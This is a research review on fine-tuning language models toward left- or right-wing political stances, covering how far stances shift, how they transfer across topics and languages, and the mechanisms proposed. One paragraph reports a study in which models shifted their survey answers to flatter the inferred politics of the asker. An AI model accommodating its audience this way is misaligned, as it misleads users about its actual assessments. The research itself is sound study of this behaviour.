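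In one test, the models ranked sets of five statements, one from each position. The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0.9 if two neighbouring statements are swapped, and −1 for a complete reversal. Training raised agreement within the conservative-right position from 0.32 to 0.63 for Phi-2, and within the progressive-left position from 0.32 to 0.57 for Mistral. With both training and a prompt, Mistral's progressive-left and conservative-right versions ranked the statements in largely opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.61.

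Small differences in these rankings mean little. The correlation between Phi-2's progressive-left and left-wing versions after training is 0.45 in the main text and 0.32 in the appendix. The models were also tested on the same ranking task they had been trained on.

Political tests produced clearer results. On the Political Compass, the progressive-left models were 2.44 points to the left of the centrist ones with prompting alone, and 7.38 points after training. Neighbouring positions stayed close together on the economic axis, with gaps of 1.0 point between the two left positions and 1.9 between the two right ones. Neither gap was statistically significant. The training clearly separated left, centre and right, but not all five positions.

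In the last test, the researchers asked the models whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills. They converted the answers into a score from 0 (progressive left) to 1 (conservative right) and compared it with the scores of real politicians. They report that the trained models consistently did better than the prompted ones, but this depends on how close a score must be to count as a match. Under the standard they describe, which is within one standard deviation of the politicians' average, the trained and prompted models each matched their assigned position in 7 of 15 cases. The ticks in their results table seem to follow a looser standard that covers roughly the middle 95% of politicians, under which the trained models matched in 13 cases and the prompted ones in 8.

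Training even moved all three progressive-left models towards the centre on this test. Llama 3 scored 0.11 with a prompt and 0.26 after training. The description of each bill included the sponsor's party, so a prompted model could do well by supporting its own side. The compass results show that training has a strong effect, but the bill results don't show that it works better than a prompt.

### Belief or mimicry?

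Paschalides and colleagues ask in their title whether such models adopt beliefs or only mimic them. They argue that explicit prompts and a simple choice between left and right often produce "superficial mimicry", and they used several kinds of task to teach the principles behind a position. Their tests can show whether a model's stance persists when the task changes and the ideological label is removed. If it does, simple copying of phrases would not explain it, but the tests can't show whether the model believes anything.

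The results on that narrower question are mixed. The models kept their general direction in rankings, questionnaires and decisions on bills, even when no prompt named the ideology. But the progressive-left models moved further left on the compass and closer to the centre on bills, which would be odd if they had learned a set of principles. An answer from the conservative-right version of Phi-2 also shows how superficial the position can be. It takes the conservative view that greater acceptance of transgender people is "somewhat bad for society", but then, with the caution typical of a chatbot, stresses respect for everyone and describes the subject as complex.

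A model's text is also an imperfect guide to what training has changed inside it. Tam pushed the internal activity of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B in a partisan direction. An internal measure of partisanship shifted by the same amount in both, but the base model's text became partisan while the instruction-tuned model's stayed balanced. A model can therefore give neutral answers despite having partisan internal structure. Similarly, training might make a model's answers partisan by changing how it expresses itself, with little change to that structure.

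Another test is whether a stance depends on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models leaned left by default, but their answers shifted right when the asker was a conservative Republican. Shifts to the right were eight times as large as shifts to the left. The paper interprets this as accommodation to the audience rather than a fixed disposition, although the models' initial left lean could explain part of the difference in size.

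None of the four training studies varied the asker's politics in this way. A partisan model that agreed with both conservative and progressive askers would have learned little more than a default tone. Current models can change their answers greatly on request. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, the prompt accounted for roughly 88% to 93% of the variation in the compass scores of seven leading models, and the choice of model accounted for less than 3%. The models that Liu and colleagues trained on one-sided data were much harder to redirect, which suggests that training can create something more stable than role-play. But resistance doesn't prove conviction, because the models in Dierking and colleagues' experiments often resisted when they could no longer identify the other side's answer.

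"Mimicry" fits *PoliTune*'s sample answer on inflation, which uses progressive phrases to support a conservative priority. It fits less well when a model's stance carries over to a new task without a label. At most, the evidence supports a general tendency to favour one side, which is more than a set of phrases but much less coherent than a politician's ideology.

### Do models move further left or right?

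Because most models start left of centre, comparing how far they move left and right requires their exact positions before and after training. Rozado and *PoliTune* show these positions only in plots, and the Swiss study doesn't use a left–right score.

Other studies differ on whether models move as far to one side as to the other. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, GPT-4.1 shifted by similar amounts in both directions after training on left-leaning or right-leaning economic answers. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment on immigration, a model that already leaned towards support moved only part of the way to opposition. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* tested prompts instead of training and found that a right-authoritarian label moved every model as intended, while a left-libertarian label had mixed effects on the economic views of smaller models. Where the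 right-wing training answers are milder than the left-wing ones, as in IdeoINST, that may also explain a smaller shift to the right.

### Cost and loss of ability

Changing a small model's political stance takes little hardware. *PoliTune* used a single A40 graphics card. Paschalides and colleagues stored the model's weights in compressed form, which let them use a T4 with only 16 gigabytes of memory. Rozado needed no hardware because OpenAI did the training. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) trained each of its four models on a single card with 48 gigabytes.

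It is less clear how much data a broad shift requires. *PoliTune* moved its models with fewer than 3,000 pairs per side, while Rozado used more than ten times as many passages. Neither study measured how the effect grew with the amount of data, and their models, methods and tests all differed, so these counts can't be used to compare the efficiency of pairs and passages. Experiments on a single topic have used as few as 100 examples.

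None of the four studies reports testing general abilities, such as mathematics or coding, after training. The best recent evidence comes from *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, where accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. But political training might do more harm to performance on tasks that involve political judgement. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* cites a 2023 study in which partisan training made models worse at detecting misinformation.

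Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to follow a required format, whatever the data is about. Kamal and colleagues planned 2,880 political tests but completed only 2,693 because some of their fine-tuned models could not answer every question.

### Newer models

The four studies used models released in 2024 or earlier. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* extends the basic finding to GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, although its training data covered a narrower subject. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues came closer to training on a broad mix of issues in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (November 2026). They fine-tuned models on either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's Grok wrote, using 52,304 articles from each, matched by subject.

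The experiments measured how readily a model accepts a user's argument, rather than the position it takes itself. Before fine-tuning, four open models from the Qwen and Llama families were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. The difference remained when both users defended the same position for different reasons, such as when one opposed a tax increase because it would burden workers and the other because it would give the state too much power. Fine-tuning could largely erase or reverse the preference, depending on the training text.

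This suggests that political training can change how a model treats the people it talks to, as well as what it says about policy. The encyclopedias also differ in style, sources and accuracy, so politics may not explain the whole change.

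## Does a stance trained on one issue or in one language carry over to others?

A model trained on one-sided answers about a single issue often changes its answers on other issues too. In some experiments those other answers swing almost completely from left to right, while in others they change without moving towards either side.

### One topic out of six

Chen and colleagues tested transfer with IdeoINST, their set of paired answers on six topics. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side of one topic, then had each model answer questions on all six. GPT-4 labelled these answers, and the labels give a bias score from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right).

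Some questions belong to two topics, such as one about race and policing. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to find these questions and removed them from the training sets but kept them in the test sets. The test on race could therefore include questions about crime, which would make transfer look somewhat larger than it is for a model trained on crime and guns.

The table gives bias scores for two of the six topics used for right-leaning training, calculated from the shares of left and right answers that the paper reports.

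| Tested topic | Llama-2, untrained | Llama-2, trained on immigration | Llama-2, trained on the economy | GPT-3.5, untrained | GPT-3.5, trained on immigration | GPT-3.5, trained on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.48 | −0.11 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Economy | −0.66 | −0.18 | +0.88 | −0.78 | +0.62 | +0.94 |
| Gender | −0.78 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.85 | +0.40 | +0.45 |
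| Immigration | −0.02 | +0.88 | +0.20 | −0.29 | +0.87 | +0.78 |
| Race | −0.83 | −0.19 | +0.39 | −0.82 | +0.53 | +0.70 |
| Science | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.27 | −0.52 | +0.16 | +0.34 |

After training on right-leaning answers about immigration, GPT-3.5 leaned right on every topic. It moved further on the economy (1.40 points) than on immigration (1.16) because it had started further left on the economy. The same answers affected Llama-2 much less consistently. It moved far to the right on gender and race but stayed left of centre, and it moved slightly left on guns.

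How far a stance spreads also depends on the topic of the training data. Training Llama-2 on right-leaning answers about the economy, gender, race or science left it at or right of centre on all six topics. The stance spread much less from answers about guns or immigration, even though GPT-4 had recognised far more of the right-leaning answers on those two topics as right-wing than it had on gender, race or science. Clearly partisan training answers therefore do not seem to guarantee wide transfer.

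The models moved far to the right, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, partly because they had more room to move in that direction. Llama-2 started so far left on the economy, gender and race that it could hardly move further left. Guns, immigration and science give a fairer comparison, since it started near zero on all three. Left-leaning training on other topics moved its scores on these three by an average of 0.65, while right-leaning training moved them by 0.18. GPT-3.5 did not show this imbalance on guns, the topic where it started closest to the centre. Left-leaning training on other topics took its average score on guns to −0.83, and right-leaning training took it to +0.80.

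In the printed prompt for collecting test answers, the model is told to give a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology". The scores therefore measure which side a model takes when told to take one, and ordinary users might see a weaker effect.

To check whether the results depended on the questions or the judge, the researchers gave the models the Political Compass propositions and had Claude 3 Sonnet label the answers. Right-leaning training shifted GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the topic, but Llama-2 by only 0.03 to 0.34. Left-leaning training shifted both models by 0.35 to 0.71. Bias in GPT-4's judging therefore cannot explain the transfer, and the weak rightward transfer in Llama-2 also appears in this test.

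The paper suggests that larger models are easier to steer. Of the four models compared, GPT-3.5 shifted the most and GPT-2 XL, the smallest, shifted the least. But the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 often shifted less than the 7-billion one, apparently because it had started further left, so the evidence that size alone has an effect is weak.

### How little partisan data is enough?

Chen and colleagues tested how much training data a stance needs to carry over to other issues. They trained Llama-2 on 100, 500 or about 1,000 answers on gender and tested it on the economy, race and immigration. With 100 left-leaning answers, its scores on the economy and race came close to −1, and its score on immigration fell to about −0.7. Training on 500 answers moved the scores only a little further.

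A hundred right-leaning answers also clearly shifted the model's stance on the economy and race, but barely changed its score on immigration. Even the full set raised that score only to +0.22. The paper's claim that 100 examples can shift a model across topics therefore holds for leftward training, but for only two of the three topics in rightward training.

The researchers then mixed 1,000 partisan answers on gender with 10,000 or 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset. The model still shifted substantially when only about one example in fifty was partisan. This shows that a large amount of ordinary data does not cancel out a slant, but the model was still trained on all 1,000 partisan answers. A dataset with the same proportion but only 20 partisan answers in 1,000 examples might shift the model much less. Training on Alpaca alone also moved the model left, so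 the mixtures should be compared with a model trained only on Alpaca.

### Two hundred answers about economics

The answers in IdeoINST openly take sides on guns, race and immigration. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (July 2026) instead uses material that a company could plausibly include in a training set without concern. Claude Opus 4 answered 200 technical economics questions from a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced perspective, with instructions to write in dry academic prose and avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics.

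One question is what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. The right-leaning answer stresses the efficiency costs of taxing capital and favours taxing consumption. The left-leaning answer describes taxing capital income and wealth as essential to a progressive system. Academic economists defend both positions, and all the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation screening.

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked the copies open questions in ten areas outside economics, including criminal justice, health, education and cultural taste. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Training on the right-leaning set shifted the average score by −0.186, and training on the left-leaning set shifted it by +0.168. An appendix that lists the ten areas separately gives average shifts of about 0.20 in each direction. Both models shifted significantly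 in every area. The right-trained model moved most on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13).

The effect extended to questions about shopping, food and holidays, though it was mostly smaller there. It nearly disappeared on control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The researchers also asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. Right-trained models chose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" more often than before, and left-trained models chose them less often. Since these directions have no political content, part of what spreads may be an association between words.

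Other datasets came closer to what businesses might actually use:

| Training data for GPT-4.1 | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Academic economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.186 |
| Academic economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 |
| Business and finance advice, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
| Business and finance advice, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |
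| Explainers from right-leaning think tanks | 147 | −0.07 |
| Explainers from left-leaning think tanks | 92 | +0.11 |

The business advice covered matters such as whether to finance an acquisition with bonds or bank debt, yet it produced a shift roughly three-quarters as large as the one from academic economics. The workplace advice produced an even larger shift with fewer examples, but that is less surprising because it includes positions on pronouns, pay equity and structural disadvantage. The think-tank explainers had a smaller effect, but because people wrote them, they show that transfer doesn't require text from another language model.

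The balanced answers give the best control, though training on them also moved GPT-4.1 about 0.05 to the right. A model trained on textbook economics presumably mentions incentives and costs more than an ordinary chatbot does, and a judge may read that as conservative. Relative to the balanced copy, the right-leaning answers shifted the model by about 0.15 and the left-leaning answers by about 0.25.

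The same control helps in interpreting the most alarming outputs. When asked leading questions, the right-trained model attributed racial disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences, and the left-trained model argued that redistribution usually requires violence or the threat of it. On 85 prompts about far-right ideas, the original model scored 0.14 on an extremity scale from 0 to 1, the balanced model 0.29 and the right-trained model 0.40. More than half of the right-trained model's increase therefore has no clear connection with right-wing content, and may come from the academic voice or from a general weakening of safety training.

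### Examples in the prompt and neutral data in the mix

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also compares fine-tuning with few-shot prompting. The researchers put five of the training answers in a prompt for the original GPT-4.1 and told the model to keep the same perspective on all topics. On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did (−0.21 compared with −0.26 in the right-leaning case).

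On other topics, five left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model by an average of 0.15, close to the 0.20 from fine-tuning. Five right-leaning examples moved it by about 0.01, while fine-tuning moved it by more than 0.20. The paper recommends few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview the effect of fine-tuning. These figures suggest that the preview works well for a leftward shift but would miss nearly all of a rightward one. The comparison is also uneven, because fine-tuning used 200 examples and went through them four times.

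Adding neutral data weakened the right-leaning slant far more than the left-leaning one. The researchers added 200 everyday and coding requests to each economics set, so that half of the examples were neutral. The left-trained model kept about half of its shift and still leaned significantly further left in all ten areas. The right-trained model kept an average shift of 0.02, which remained significant in only two areas, environment and science.

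That seems to conflict with the Llama-2 result, where a slant persisted despite fifty times as much neutral data. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. IdeoINST is openly political, and the Llama-2 mixtures contained 1,000 partisan answers instead of 200. In the economics experiment, GPT-4.1 had written the neutral answers, so half of its training examples reflected its original behaviour.

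Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, moved much less than GPT-4.1. Training on right-leaning economics answers shifted its written answers by −0.04, and training on left-leaning ones shifted them by +0.09. The balanced answers, used as a control, shifted them by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning set did, so only the leftward transfer clearly differed from the control. The models did differ when forced to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing option. The original Gemma picked the left-wing option 39% of the time, the balanced copy 32% and the right-trained copy 21%. Longer training and larger LoRA matrices both increased the shifts in written answers, so a more intensive run might have brought Gemma closer to GPT-4.1.

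### Large shifts in prose, small shifts in a survey

The GPT-4.1 models also answered 1,506 multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew survey questions. The score is how closely a model's answers match those of Democrats, minus how closely they match those of Republicans. It moved from about +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training. These changes are much smaller than the shifts of nearly 0.2 in prose.

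Results from other fixed-choice tests in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* help to explain the gap:

| Test | Original GPT-4.1 | Balanced economics | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing option chosen from a pair | 70% | 59% | 42% | 86% |
| OpinionQA score | +0.047 | +0.034 | +0.008 | +0.072 |
| Political Compass, economic axis | −8.38 | −3.50 | −4.00 | −10.00 |
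| Political Compass, social axis | −8.10 | −5.74 | −6.62 | −9.49 |

The first row shows that right-leaning training changed which answers the models chose, as well as how they wrote. When the researchers offered a left-wing and a right-wing answer to 159 questions, the share of left-wing choices fell by 28 percentage points after the training. They presented each pair in both orders, since a fixed order would have inflated the rightward shift, in this case by about two-fifths.

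The scale of the OpinionQA score explains much more, because no model can score higher than the distance between the parties' answers, and on many survey questions that distance is small. If the answers of Democrats and Republicans lie 0.1 apart on average, a model that copied the Democrats perfectly would match them with a score of 1 and the Republicans with 0.9, so its final score would be +0.1. A fall from +0.047 to +0.008 removes most of the model's lean towards Democrats.

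The average also hides large differences between topics. On a 2020 survey about guns, the left-trained model scored +0.21 and the right-trained one −0.03. On automation and trust in science, the scores were almost identical. Americans of both parties give fairly similar answers about robots and jobs, so there was little partisan difference to measure on automation. The parties disagree sharply about race, yet the two models scored 0.00 and +0.01 on it, so training on economics seems to have had no effect on those answers.

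Writing style probably explains another part of the gap. The judge is instructed to look for implicit signals, such as whether an answer frames a problem in individual or collective terms, and a survey answer contains no framing. The researchers also rewrote the economics answers in the plain style of a chatbot, keeping the same arguments. The right-leaning chatbot version shifted the model's written answers less than the academic version did (−0.13 against −0.20), but it shifted the forced choices more, with only 33% on the left. Some of the academic models' score on written answers therefore seems to come from sounding like an economist.

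The balanced model ended up further right than the right-trained model on both axes of the compass, so the right-trained model's shift of more than four points on the economic axis can't be attributed to right-leaning content.

### From English to other languages

Among Western European languages, training in English seems to change a model's politics in the other languages too. If so, a company that tests only one language could miss changes in the others, and a developer could not give a model different politics for different countries just by training it in their languages.

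Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, first tested models that had no extra political training. They asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice applications in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Language made little difference among the six models whose answers stayed consistent when the wording changed. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

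A model that gives similar answers in five languages may have learned one stance that it applies in all of them, or five separate stances that happen to agree. To find out which, the researchers trained models in English alone and checked whether their answers in the other four languages shifted too.

The training data used 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos in seven countries, including the United States, Ireland and South Africa. Each training example showed a statement and asked whether the model agreed. In the left-leaning dataset, the preferred answer agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones. The right-leaning dataset reversed this. Each statement appeared with the answer options in both orders, which made 20,000 examples per dataset. Half of the preferred answers were agreements, so a model could not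 succeed by simply agreeing more often.

Weeber and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5, a smaller Microsoft model, on contrasting pairs reduced to a word or two. On most of the eight policy issues, both models moved in the intended direction in all five languages. Training moved them further right than left, as one would expect from models that already leaned left. Only one difference between languages was statistically significant, on the welfare state in the right-trained Llama.

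The researchers chose the statements by matching manifesto categories to the eight issues in the test. When they used a standard left–right index for manifestos instead, the models moved less, probably because that index includes many subjects that the test did not cover. The experiment therefore shows transfer between languages on largely the same issues, but provides little evidence about transfer between topics.

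Two details weaken the claim that the shift is uniform. Each issue had only 16 to 55 statements, so a moderate difference between languages could easily have not been statistically significant. Training also made the models less reliable outside English. The share of answers that clearly agreed or disagreed fell from 98% to 87% in French, but only from 99% to 96% in English, though the figures from before training average over more models. The researchers suggest that the trained models may sometimes have replied in the wrong language.

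The economics experiment tests both kinds of transfer at once. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* tested the GPT-4.1 models in German on 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting advice application. The original model agreed most with the Greens (86%). After training on the left-leaning economics answers, it agreed most with Die Linke, the party furthest to the left (93%). After training on the right-leaning answers, it still agreed most with the Greens, but its agreement with the free-market FDP rose from 49% to 63%. After training on the chatbot version of the right-leaning answers, it agreed most with the FDP (77%).

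So English text about economics can change how a model answers German questions on a wide range of policies. But all of this evidence comes from widely spoken Western languages. The results might differ for languages in which a model has less training data, or for questions about a very different party system.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Weeber and colleagues also had their models write short opinionated statements on opposed policies, such as privatisation and public ownership. They picked four issues on which training had strongly changed the models' agree-or-disagree answers. Llama 3.1 70B rated how far each statement supported the policy. Since every policy was paired with its opposite, a model that praised whatever it was asked about would have scored zero.

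Almost all the models still wrote left-leaning statements, including those trained towards the right. As expected, the left-trained models leaned furthest left and the right-trained models leaned left the least. The researchers take this as confirmation that their main result carries over to open answers. The direction of the change does carry over, but a user who asked the right-trained models for an opinion would mostly have received a mildly left-wing one. The prompts they print for this test are also in English, so it remains unclear whether the change in writing extends to other languages.

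The most likely reason is that the training involved no writing. DPO raised the probability of a few words of agreement or disagreement, and a model can learn to choose those words without changing how it builds an argument. Dierking and colleagues found a similar difference between choosing an answer and arguing for it.

Training on paragraphs had a broader effect. After GPT-4.1 was trained on economics essays, both its writing and the options it picked changed. This suggests that training on writing changes a model's choices more readily than training on choices changes its writing, although the two experiments used different models, data and training methods. Written answers therefore seem to be the better training data for a model meant to write partisan text.

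### When transfer is coherent, patchy or absent

A model's political stance can change even when its training data doesn't mention politics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy was trained on 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

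Both models changed in much the same way. When asked to rate their support for nine political positions and institutions from 0 to 9, both gave higher ratings than the original model to gun rights, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one. Both often gave the US immigration enforcement agency a 0, whereas the original model had given it a 5.

The answers also became less certain. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on one number for eight of the nine questions, while the trained models spread theirs widely. When Terry asked the trained models to explain their more surprising ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or produced nonsense. One version of the Southern model answered 1 out of 9 for support for gay marriage and then called marriage equality a basic human right.

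Terry offers two explanations. The models may have learned to state opinions where the original model avoided them, or training may have damaged their coherence. The second is especially plausible because the same question appeared in the training data about a hundred times, with a different answer each time. Training on such data teaches a model to spread its probability over many answers, and this tendency may have carried over to the ratings. A third model trained on teams from all over the country would have shown how much of the change was unrelated to region.

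Training on musical taste gave a very different result. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Claude wrote contrasting answers to 100 short questions about music. The "right" answers expressed a preference for country music and the "left" answers for pop, indie and hip-hop, with no mention of parties or policies. GPT-4.1 trained on the country-music answers shifted about 0.22 to the right across the ten political areas, slightly more than the model trained on right-leaning economics. It moved into the right-authoritarian quarter of the Political Compass, and its answers were closest to the positions of the AfD, the furthest-right party in the German parliament. The version trained on the "left" answers shifted about 0.15 to the left.

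Music and sport are both matters of taste, so a lack of political content can't explain why only one of them produced a clear direction. The music answers contain attitudes as well as preferences. One recommends classic songs for children because their lyrics "aren't filthy", which suggests a certain kind of person in a way that a football team's name does not. The music questions also varied, and each had an answer from both sides. But the target models differed too, and Terry asked for single digits, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

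A second pair of music datasets allows a closer comparison because the model and training method stayed the same. One set of answers was written in the voice of a snobbish admirer of classical music, and the other defended popular taste. GPT-4.1 trained on the classical set moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08) and on politics outside the West (+0.10), and its average shift was close to zero. The researchers note that a music professor with strict standards does not fit neatly on the political right. Such a person might well defend both hierarchy in art and strict environmental laws.

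Preference data can also be too weak a signal to change a model's opinions at all. One small experiment used DPO to train four copies of a Qwen model, each on everyday conversations rated by people in a different country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico), with about 600 preference pairs per country. The copies differed slightly in habits such as the use of colons, but none matched its own country's survey answers reliably better than the other copies did. This suggests that a model does not automatically pick up the politics of its raters' country, though it is weak evidence about larger models because this one had only half a billion parameters.

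The best-supported explanation for these differences is that training transfers more broadly when the answers consistently point to one political side. Answers on the economy or on country music suggest a recognisable political type, and training on them transferred broadly. The classical-music answers suggest a mixed type, and transfer was patchy. Lists of teams and ratings of everyday chat suggest hardly any type, and training on them produced no coherent political shift.

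Consistency cannot be the only cause, because training on the same right-leaning answers about immigration made GPT-3.5 conservative on every topic, while Llama-2 stayed left of centre on all topics except immigration. A model's starting lean also matters. Leftward slants generally needed fewer examples than rightward ones, and in GPT-4.1 they survived dilution better. It is much less certain whether a more capable model transfers a stance more readily, because no experiment has varied capability while keeping the starting lean and the training method the same.

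## Why does a trained stance spread, and can the spread be limited?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why training on one issue changes a model's answers on others. Opinions on different issues may depend on the same features inside the model, the training answers may suggest a persona that the model adopts, or the model may learn a partisan style that judges recognise on any topic. Each explanation implies a different way of limiting the spread.

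### What each explanation predicts

The shared-feature explanation starts from the correlation between people's opinions. For example, someone who supports welfare programmes is also more likely to support trade unions and higher taxes on the wealthy. A model that learns to predict what people write may come to use the same internal features for left-wing views on all these subjects, so training it on one subject changes its answers on the others. If so, researchers should be able to find these features, alter them to shift the model's stance on many topics, and reduce the spread by protecting them from change during training. The explanation also predicts that training a model on one opinion should not shift its stance on opinions that people hold independently of that one.

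Under the persona explanation, the training answers are evidence about what sort of person would write them, and the model comes to answer other questions as that person would. If this is right, training should change the model's taste and manner as well as its politics. The changes should also depend on who seems to be speaking, and a persona with mixed politics should produce mixed shifts.

The style explanation involves the smallest change in the model. It holds that the model learns phrases and a tone that a judge reads as left-wing or right-wing whatever the subject. If so, the shift should be smaller on tests that involve no prose, and it should change substantially if the training answers are rewritten in another tone with the same content.

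More than one of these three explanations can be true. A model probably represents a persona with features that many topics share, and a person's style is part of the persona. Some experiments therefore count against one explanation without distinguishing between the other two.

### Opinions that go together

*Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj et al., 2024) tested whether language models reproduce the correlations among people's opinions. In a survey, 564 Americans rated 64 statements from "certainly false" to "certainly true", and a statistical analysis grouped the statements into nine clusters, including supernatural beliefs and partisan issues. The researchers then gave a model each respondent's demographic details and opinion on one statement, and had it predict the respondent's other opinions. Adding an opinion from the same cluster cut GPT-4o mini's average error from 1.33 to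 1.16 points on a scale from −3 to +3, while adding one from a different cluster did not reduce the error (1.35).

All four models in the experiment showed this pattern, which favours the shared-feature explanation, but the effect was small for politics. Knowing one supernatural belief reduced the error in predicting the others by 0.29 to 1.32 points, depending on the model, compared with only 0.02 to 0.13 for partisan issues. These figures come from prompting, so they measure which opinions a model associates with one another, not what happens when training changes one of them.

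Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for the shared features directly in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and found that political perspectives correspond to directions in a model's internal activity, with similar perspectives closer together.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used attention heads to steer Llama 3.1 8B without retraining it. They had the model read 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English, and trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell the two apart. The most informative head allowed 90% accuracy. They then selected the best 256 of the model's 1,024 heads and, while the model was answering, added this to each head's output:

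change = α × σ × v

Here v is the direction from the head's average output on one set of texts to its average on the other, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α sets the strength. With α at 25, the model's Political Compass scores moved as intended under all 11 wordings of the prompt. The same directions, derived from English texts, also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

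This supports shared features over style as the explanation, because the model was choosing among fixed options and English phrases could not have helped it in Turkish. It may also explain why training in English changes a model's politics in other languages. But an α of 25 is a drastic intervention that pushes each head 25 standard deviations from its usual output. In Turkish, steering in one direction raised the number of unusable answers from fewer than one to about 33 out of 62. The experiment also shows only that these features can change a model's stance, not that fine-tuning changes it the same way.

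A partisan direction can contain style as well as opinion. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find one in Llama 3.1 8B. The direction correctly ranks a Republican tweet against a Democratic one about 94% of the time. Steering the model along it reversed some of the model's positions. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of equitable health care when steered one way and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered the other. For "Repealing Obamacare would", however, both versions opposed repeal, with the left-steered version quoting a Democratic senator and the right-steered version citing medical associations. On adding judges to the Supreme Court, the left-steered version called the idea a threat to democracy and the right-steered version defended its legality, roughly the reverse of the parties' positions.

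A model may also have more than one political direction. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, then used the statements to find separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. The direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one, in an early layer of Llama 3 8B, but −0.17 in a late layer. These figures come from the least accurate of the paper's three methods for finding directions, but they are evidence against a single left–right axis throughout the model. If economic and civil opinions are partly separate by the time the model produces an answer, training on one should affect the other only partly.

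### Political neurons

Steering uses an existing model without fine-tuning it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues instead compared models after partisan training to find which parts had changed. They looked at neurons, the units in a model's feed-forward layers that each produce a number, called an activation, for every token.

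They took four models from the Llama and Qwen families and fine-tuned a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each on every topic in IdeoINST. For each topic, both versions then read the same questions and answers while the researchers recorded the activation of every neuron. A neuron's score on a topic is

score = √[ Σ (a_right − a_left)² / N ]

where a_right and a_left are its activations in the two versions at the same token, the sum runs over all the tokens in the answers, and N is the number of those tokens. In words, the score is the typical size of the gap between the two versions. If a neuron's activations differ by 3 on half of the tokens and by 1 on the other half, its score is √5, or about 2.2.

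The researchers kept the neurons whose scores passed a 5% threshold. They called neurons that passed on all six topics "general political neurons". For each topic, they called the remaining neurons that passed "topic-specific neurons", so a neuron that passed on five topics counts as topic-specific for all five.

They then used patching to test what the neurons do. While an untrained, left-leaning model was answering a question, they replaced only the activations of the chosen neurons with those from a right-trained version. In all four models, patching the general neurons moved the model to the right across topics, while patching the topic-specific neurons mainly moved it on that topic.

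This supports the shared-feature explanation less strongly than it seems to. There are nearly seven times as many general neurons as topic-specific ones, so patching the general ones would probably have a wider effect in any case. The researchers compared the patched model with the untrained and fine-tuned models, but not with one in which they had patched random neurons. The score also squares each difference, which removes its sign, so a neuron can count as general even if it becomes more active after right-wing training on immigration and less active after right-wing training on the economy.

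A high score also doesn't show that a neuron has anything to do with politics. Some neurons may have large activations that shift under almost any training. Others may respond to style, such as the opening concessions and stock phrases in IdeoINST's answers. Comparing two models trained on different non-political texts would show how many of the same neurons also score highly without political training.

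The paper concludes that political neurons make up roughly 5% of the model, with general neurons at about 4.35% of all neurons and topic-specific ones at about 0.65%. These two shares add up to exactly the 5% threshold. If the threshold selects the top 5% of neurons on each topic, the total would be 5% for any subject, political or not.

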